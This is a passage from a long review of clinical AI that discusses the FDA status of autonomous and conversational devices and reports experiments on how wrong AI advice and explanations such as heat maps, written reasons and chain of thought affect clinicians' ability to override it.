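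Level 4 is defined by treatment, so it leaves out some important autonomous systems. IDx-DR and Vara's triage don't change drug or device settings, so trials of such systems could fall into a lower level. The count therefore reflects research on closed-loop treatment better than research on autonomy in general. It also shows where autonomy is easiest to study. A glucose sensor gives feedback every few minutes, so both the software and the researchers can quickly check whether a dose was right.

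### Whether UpDoc is a cleared generative AI device

UpDoc also adjusts insulin, but through a conversation with the patient. On 25 June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced what it called the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform for real-time patient care. The announcement described patient-facing large language models, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). A health department spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 AI devices the FDA had authorised was generative, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

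The FDA's records describe a narrower product than the announcement does. The clearance letter (FDA, 2025; K253281, 23 December) covers a prescription "drug dose calculator" for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it by comparison with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose, the glucose targets and the rules for adjustment. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chat or voice. The software then calculates the next dose under the clinician's rules.

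Neither the letter nor FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions generative AI or a language model. The documents name a "Conversation Service" without explaining how it works. They require future changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means the same inputs must always give the same dose.

The records therefore confirm that UpDoc is a cleared device with a conversational interface, but not that the FDA reviewed or cleared a generative model. UpDoc may well use one to understand what patients say, as news reports from 2024 suggested, even if the health department does not count the device as generative. Innolitics noted in June that the announcement might refer to a newer clearance not yet in the public database. The spokesperson's later statement makes that less likely, at least for a device the FDA would call generative.

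UpDoc acts without a clinician approving each dose. The clinician exercises control beforehand through the treatment plan, and the software has limits for situations the plan did not anticipate. By default, a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions prompt a review by the clinician.

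These limits cannot fully protect against a wrong input. If a patient says her glucose is 50, which is dangerously low, and the software records 150, correct arithmetic could lead to a higher dose of insulin. Innolitics reasonably identifies this as the main risk of adding a language model to such a product. The FDA based its decision on software, cybersecurity and usability testing, with no clinical testing. Innolitics traces UpDoc's origins to a randomised trial of a voice assistant for insulin at Stanford in 2021 and 2022, but the FDA's summary does not rely on that trial.

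### TEMPO and use before authorisation

Some generative AI devices can reach patients without authorisation. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a programme, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), in which manufacturers may offer certain devices while they collect the data for a later application. Manufacturers may use this exemption only for care under ACCESS, a Medicare scheme that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions.

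The conditions include high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. The FDA plans to select up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Their devices must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not pose a potential serious risk to patients.

The legal mechanism is enforcement discretion, which the FDA also uses for some decision support software. A manufacturer asks the agency not to enforce particular rules, such as the requirement for premarket authorisation. The request can also cover the rules on informed consent and ethics review that normally protect research participants. The FDA decides case by case which rules to relax.

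In return, the FDA wants evidence that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help, and a plan to collect data, reduce risks and report problems, for example every six months. It also expects manufacturers to apply for authorisation eventually. The FDA presents the pilot as a way to learn how devices perform in everyday life, which premarket studies often don't show.

One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. The rule against serious risk is hard to apply here, because some people with depression become suicidal. The requirement for a supervising clinician offers limited protection, because the clinician may not be listening to the call and may learn of a bad reply only afterwards.

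The pilot may also produce weaker evidence than its name implies. The FDA asks applicants for performance goals and a statistical plan, but it does not list a comparison group among the information it would find useful. Depression and chronic pain tend to fluctuate, and people often seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst. Many would improve over the following months anyway, so a device could meet its goals without helping them.

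## Experiments on how far AI advice moves clinicians' decisions

The safety of clinical advice software depends partly on what clinicians do when its advice is wrong. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers beforehand and control what advice each clinician sees, so they can measure whether override is effective.

### Measuring influence

A simple measure of influence is how often clinicians who disagree with the software switch to its answer. In PRAIM, radiologists did so after 48% of safety-net alerts. A switch can correct a mistake or create one, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the software improved their decisions.

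Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted good and bad switches separately. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians recorded an answer, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They could then change their own answer. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

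| Who was right at first | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | 171 | The physician switched to the correct answer in 110 (64.3%) |
| Only the physician | 48 | The physician kept the correct answer in 31 (64.6%) |

Physicians changed their answer in 127 of these 219 decisions (58%), so CORA influenced them. The bottom row, which comes closest to directly measuring effective override, shows that physicians kept a correct answer about two-thirds of the time when CORA contradicted it.

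Regulators usually see the change in clinicians' average accuracy instead. In a multi-reader multi-case study, a group of clinicians interprets the same set of cases with and without the software. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks findings on medical images, recommends at least four weeks between the two readings so that clinicians don't remember the cases. If the software is designed to be used after a clinician's own reading, clinicians can interpret each case alone and then again immediately with the output on screen.

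These studies often report a change in AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold for calling a case positive. The AUC equals the chance that a reader rates a random patient with the disease as more suspicious than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In January 2026 the FDA cleared RevealAI-Lung, which scores how closely a lung nodule on a CT scan resembles known cancers. Ten radiologists read 108 cases, and their average AUC rose from 0.538 to 0.719 with the software, according to Innolitics' *RevealAI-Lung*. The gain is large partly because the radiologists started near chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. The test set matched benign and malignant nodules by size, which removed one of the main clues radiologists use, so the software may add less in a clinic.

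Readers can also gain little from software that performs well alone. With eyonis LCS, another lung product, readers' AUC rose only from 0.828 to 0.843. The software alone scored 0.904 in a separate test, according to Innolitics' *Median LCS (internal name) / eyonis LCS (trade name) (1.0)*. The tests differed in design, but readers may have made little use of the software's output.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of clinicians reading cancer images. Sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. These averages combine cases where the software was right with cases where it was wrong.

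### How an average gain can hide failed override

The effect of advice on accuracy depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is right. The gain is how many percentage points right advice adds to clinicians' accuracy, and the loss is how many points wrong advice takes away, each compared with working unaided on the same cases. Then:

*net effect = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss*

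Suppose the software is right in 90% of cases, right advice adds 10 points and wrong advice subtracts 30. The net effect is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, a gain of 6 points. The break-even accuracy is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, or 30 ÷ 40 = 75%. If the software were 80% accurate where its developer tested it and 70% accurate at a new hospital, it would help slightly at the first site and do harm at the second.

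In 1,000 cases, this software would lead to 90 extra correct decisions and 30 new mistakes, a net gain of 6 percentage points. Another product with the same accuracy might improve clinicians' decisions by 7 points when its advice is right and worsen them by 3 points when its advice is wrong. Its net effect would also be 6 points, but with 63 extra correct decisions and only 3 new mistakes. The two products would look equal in a study that reported only the average effect, even though clinicians override the second product's wrong advice far more effectively. The average also doesn't reflect how serious each error is, and 30 missed cancers could easily outweigh 90 avoided follow-up scans.

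Chanda and colleagues report enough detail to fill in the formula. CORA was right in 644 decisions and wrong in 92, so *p* was 87.5%. Its right answers raised physicians' accuracy from 73% to 90%, and its wrong answers lowered accuracy from 52% to 34%. Before rounding, the gain was 16.1 points and the loss 18.5, so the formula gives an 11.8-point rise, matching the study's overall increase from 70.8% to 82.6%.

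Physicians resisted CORA's wrong answers 64.6% of the time, but this rate varied with how they judged its citations. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

The formula treats gain and loss as fixed, but both can change as software improves. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a paper on a safety benchmark for medical AI, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors. If accuracy in the invented example rose from 90% to 95%, but clinicians checked less and the loss doubled to 60 points, the software would still cause 30 new mistakes per 1,000 cases.

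### Wrong advice on mammograms

In the best-known experiment with planted errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for describing breast findings. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

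| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers did not compare the results with the radiologists' accuracy without AI. If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the gain from correct suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. Wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by about 50 points if they had scored 70% unaided, but by about 20 points if they had scored 40%.

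A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean wrong care, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) points out that the category helps doctors choose that step but is not a diagnosis.

A newer British experiment used a commercial product and its real mistakes. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with software from Lunit, which marked regions it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose many cases the software got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 false alarms.

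For the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44 instead of 0.47), which suggests a less thorough search. This error of omission is serious because the readers had found most of these cancers on their own six weeks earlier.

The readers' specificity on the software's false alarms rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, although automation bias would predict a fall. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region without AI. Only two did so with AI, even though the software displayed three prompts. The readers may have found the prompts' scores, which ranged from 10 to 35, reassuring. They may also have become less willing to recall patients in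 general, which would raise specificity but lower sensitivity. Since everyone read without AI first, some of the change could also have come from practice.

The overall effect of the 32-point loss depends on how many cancers the software misses. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set. At that rate, it would have to raise detection of the other cancers by about 17 points to offset the loss. If it missed only one cancer in five, 8 points would be enough.

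In an experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, AI support raised AUC by about 4%, with no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time (Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study*). The journal article, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that with AI support, radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. It calls this a more efficient search, which is probably true when the software marks the right place. But when the software misses a cancer, the tumour is in the part of the breast that gets less attention.

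### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

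Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These scores cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors on the three flawed ones. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the adjusted difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. Like the 2023 mammography experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference comes from help that the flawed group didn't receive. The trial also had no untrained physicians,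 so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect of wrong advice.

A clinician can agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this in 260 voice consultations that thirteen family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. In some consultations an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor talked, and in the others it ran hidden from the doctor.

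When doctors could see the assistant's wrong suggestion, their leading diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 38.8%, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the doctors and the assistant. Seeing the advice therefore accounts for at most 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and a difference of that size could be due to chance in a study this small.

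The assistant also helped the doctors, who included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The difference probably exaggerates the benefit in a clinic, because the researchers did not let the unassisted doctors look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, Medsys AI.

Larger experiments show that wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate than they are unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one such experiment, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which the drop in accuracy was significant.

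### Clinicians, AI and the two together

A hospital considering removing a human reviewer needs to know how the software performs both alone and with the reviewer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it.

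Poor prompting was one possible reason. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with the clinician's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both. This worked better, and the 70 clinicians clearly improved, but they still didn't outperform the model.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
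|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Everett and colleagues give the model's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. Either way, the difference from the clinicians' assisted score was not statistically significant. A separate randomised trial of treatment decisions, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that physicians scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer, and again did not automatically outperform the model.

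Human review helps only if it prevents more errors than it adds. In the dermatology study, physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. Review therefore made the final answers about 5 percentage points less accurate than CORA's own. It is harder for reviewers to improve on more accurate software because they have fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. CORA used Llama 4 Scout in the physician study, but with GPT-5 it correctly answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions.

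Research extending beyond medicine shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

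The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone. One of the experiments shows both effects with the same interface:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

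Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. If that holds in medicine, a specialist reviewer may improve the results of software that performs slightly worse than the specialist, while a generalist may make the results of specialist-level software less accurate. This strengthens Price's point about clinics without specialists, where the only available reviewer might make the results worse.

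### Rejecting correct advice

Warnings about automation bias can obscure the opposite error, which is rejecting correct advice. In the dermatology study, physicians switched from a correct answer to CORA's wrong one in at most 17 decisions, but they kept a wrong answer in 61 decisions when CORA had offered the right one. A policy that only made them more suspicious of CORA could have lowered their overall accuracy, though it might still be worthwhile if the 17 errors were much more dangerous than the 61.

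Letting physicians verify a system's work can help them accept correct advice while doing little to help them reject incorrect advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a model that used tools whose results physicians could verify with a version without those tools. Over-reliance, or trusting an incorrect output, was similar at 23.9% with the tools and 27.4% without, but distrust of correct outputs was 4.6% with the tools and 52.9% without.

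### Differences by experience

Less experienced clinicians often gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Much of that gain disappeared when the model gave biased answers. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested BI-RADS category that was too high.

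Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. Very experienced radiologists in that experiment were still wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The British screening readers were also experienced, with a median of 14 years. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, years of practice made no significant difference to scores, perhaps because nearly all the participants were in internal medicine and faced deliberately difficult cases. So a hospital cannot assume that a senior reviewer's override will be effective.

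### What test cases leave out

Test sets contain far more disease than ordinary practice. Two-thirds of the British experiment's mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in routine screening. Readers who expect to find cancer may search harder and recall patients more readily. The FDA accepts these enriched sets because a study with a realistic case mix could need impractically many patients, but it warns that enrichment will probably change how readers perform.

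Wrong advice is also much more common in these experiments than in practice. It made up 30% of the main set in the 2023 mammography study and half of the cases for the Pakistani physicians who received flawed recommendations. People who see an error every few cases may become suspicious. A radiologist who has seen the software be right for weeks may check less, so the loss from each wrong output could be larger in practice. But mistakes in an experiment don't harm patients, so some participants may check less than they would at work. The experiments therefore show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but not how often it will do so in a particular hospital.

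Written cases remove some of the clinician's advantages because the physician and the model receive the same text. The physician cannot notice that a patient looks unwell or that the notes contain the wrong medication. Comparisons with AI alone therefore make human review look less useful than it would be in ordinary care. *First, do NOHARM* uses real questions that doctors sent to specialists, which lack some context and include distracting details. This makes the cases more realistic, but there is still no patient to examine.

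Ordinary care also has later chances to correct a mistake, such as another reader, a blood test or a follow-up visit. An experiment that scores one answer per case counts an error that a colleague would catch the next morning the same as one that nobody would catch. Later care can also spread a mistake, if the first doctor's wrong diagnosis goes into the record and influences the people who read it.

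### Tested remedies

The main trial of having clinicians form a judgement before seeing the AI's doesn't show a benefit, though the practice is plausible and many radiologists recommend it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls it the easiest protection available. In the trial, Everett and colleagues randomised clinicians to see the AI's opinion first or to record their own first. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for care.

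The trial did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so it could not test whether answering first helps clinicians resist bad advice, which is the main reason for having them answer first. When the AI is usually right, any method that makes people keep their own opinion is likely to lower average performance. Answering first did not fully protect the physicians in the dermatology study, who all did so and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

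The order in which the clinician and the AI answer can also affect the AI's analysis. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently, but they saw signs that its analysis drew on the clinician's answers, which would make it a poor check on them. A hospital could avoid this by withholding the clinician's answers until the model has given its own.

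There is better evidence for warnings about individual recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, the average of ratings from three other language models and a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

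This is promising, but the trial tested the two warnings together, so it doesn't show which of them worked. The lights may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. Other models can often detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but if they learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT and show a green light. That could make physicians less likely to override ChatGPT when it is wrong.

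After the 2023 mammography study, Dratsch suggested showing the software's confidence in each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, RSNA reported. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, displaying confidence made no significant difference on average. Giving the AI and the person different parts of the work, as autonomous triage does, looked somewhat better, but only three experiments had tried it and the result was not statistically significant.

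Feedback may help clinicians learn when to trust a system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the same pooled results. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever performed best alone, and without it they did slightly worse. The evidence is tentative, because none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, and the difference of 0.34 standard deviations had a credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

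Feedback is hard to provide in breast screening because radiologists may wait years to learn whether they were right to dismiss an alert. A department could instead have radiologists practise with the software on old exams whose outcomes are known, including some that the software got wrong.

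## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Developers often add explanations to their software in the hope that clinicians who can see why the system gave an output will know when to override it. This works only if the explanation reflects what the model computed and the clinician recognises a bad reason and acts on it. But an explanation might make all advice more persuasive, so an experiment must report results for wrong advice separately to test whether explanations help clinicians reject it.

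### Five kinds of explanation

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be faithful without being medically sound, or the reverse. For example, a paragraph may correctly describe the signs of pneumonia but have nothing to do with how a network reached that diagnosis.

A heat map might colour the lower part of one lung on an X-ray labelled "pneumonia". Grad-CAM, a common way to make these maps, usually works on a coarse grid from deep inside the network. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested a chest X-ray model whose grid was seven squares by seven. A coloured patch on such a coarse grid can cover rib, heart and lung together, and it doesn't show what the network detected there.

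Feature contributions list the patient data that raised or lowered a model's score, such as fast breathing and low oxygen in an alert about a deteriorating patient. One method, LIME, derives this list from a simpler model that imitates the original. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, warns that this approximation may misrepresent the original model. In a study Hildt describes, researchers applied LIME to three neural networks that classified brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, each with more than 82% accuracy. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. A doctor looking at the highlighted scans could not tell whether the networks used different regions or LIME misrepresented what they used.

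Software can also show similar past cases with their diagnoses, such as photographs of moles that resemble the patient's. These cases are a faithful explanation if the model uses them to produce its output. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a sepsis model that estimates the risk of death under each treatment from the most similar patients in its records. If a developer instead adds an image search to a separate classifier, the pictures may look convincing even though the classifier did not use them.

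Stated uncertainty, such as "melanoma, 90%", is an explanation only in a loose sense, because it shows the clinician how much to trust an output without giving a reason. It is misleading if outputs marked 90% are right only 70% of the time.

Language models can write explanations for their answers. Kayser and colleagues' model chose a finding first and then wrote a reason to fit it, so it justified its wrong findings too. Other models write step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, before they answer. This can improve the answer, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that the text doesn't always represent how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary of the reasoning, which a smaller model may have written.

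### The Jabbour trial

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard report a randomised trial of heat maps that explain AI predictions. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six cases came with AI predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone.

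Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia, as Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report. Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI, and their accuracy changed as follows:

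| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up 2.9 points | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased | Down 11.3 points | Down about 9 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The biased models should have been a favourable test of the maps, because the maps highlighted the wrong part of the body. But to spot the error, a clinician had to understand what the colours meant and realise that the model should not have been using bone. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that about 67% of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased.

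Some clinicians may also notice that an explanation is strange and accept it anyway. Lack and colleagues describe a study in paediatric care in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts. Some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't".

The JAMA trial tested one kind of explanation on written cases, and its participants had little practice with heat maps. The researchers suggested that text explanations might work better, and later experiments have tested this.

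### Written reasons

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images. Software suggested one finding for each image, and 70% of its suggestions were right. The suggestion came with no explanation for 20 images, a heat map for 20, written reasons for 20 and both for the other 20. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy over all the images. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written reasons than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

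Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a highly rated written explanation than when it had no explanation. Three radiologists had rated the explanations by how much correct information each contained. An explanation can contain correct information even when the suggestion is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but the software's diagnosis of the cause is incorrect.

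Combining text with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. But hospitals cannot ensure that wrong advice comes with a visibly poor explanation, and better language models will probably make this warning sign rarer.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached the more favourable conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct GPT-4's errors. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists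 who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Their figures for wrong advice don't support that conclusion. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. Without it, they followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by getting radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, which they followed 91% to 94% of the time with it and 81% to 90% without it. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). A regression that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but the effect was not significant in cases where all formats were equally right or wrong.

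Radiologists did worse with the ranked lists, giving the top diagnosis as their own answer 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The comparison is rough because the top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, while the step-by-step version was wrong in only four.

Citations can have a similar effect to written reasons. In Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA, physicians resisted fewer wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them, but they also adopted more right ones (77% with such a citation, 34% without). CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others, so a physician who trusts well-cited answers will usually be right but will find the exceptions harder to catch. The researchers did not randomise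 the citations, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

### Pictures, experience and mixed results

In some experiments, explanations raised average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Heat maps added less than a percentage point, which was not significant. These averages do not show whether explanations helped anyone reject a wrong prediction. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* cannot show this either, because all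 the advice in that experiment was correct.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists did better with visual explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with ones based on typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware that the format influenced them.

An explanation may also affect experts and beginners differently. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists the formats as a confidence score alone, similar images, heat maps and text from a language model. Lack and colleagues report that lay people showed more automation bias when they saw explanations, while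 experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied glaucoma referrals from primary care. Explanations added after the model's prediction made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. People working with the AI were also less accurate than the AI alone, which was 80% accurate. These results are a concern for software meant to bring specialist knowledge to non-specialists.

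The table includes one experiment that may not be clinical, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), because it reports right and wrong advice separately.

| Experiment | Comparison | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Written reasons against heat maps | 6.6 points more accurate if the explanation was poor | 6.2 points less accurate |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning against a single diagnosis | Followed 91–94% against 81–90% | Followed 30% against 25–31% |
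| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written reasons against none | Followed 74.6% against 69.9% | Rejected 37.7% against 40.0%, not significant |
| Gomez and colleagues | Explanations added afterwards against none | Not reported here | Followed more often |

Written explanations mostly made people more willing to accept advice, and there is little sign that they helped them override it when it was wrong. Heat maps look less risky than text, but the JAMA trial gives no good reason to rely on them.

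### What clinicians want from an explanation

In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, two explanation methods listed the main factors behind the alert. For one patient, only one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm. For the other, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

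The disagreement between methods didn't worry the participants much as long as the alert was right. Six of the 14 said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, and seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. Six asked to see how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. Participants thought explanations would matter most for junior staff, complicated patients and unfamiliar tools.

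An explanation that prompts a nurse to check a patient's breathing can be useful even if the model relied on something else. But every alert in the scenarios was correct, so the interviews cannot show whether explanations would help anyone dismiss a false one. Twelve participants also linked trust to agreement with their own thinking, but an explanation can match a clinician's thinking when the clinician is wrong.

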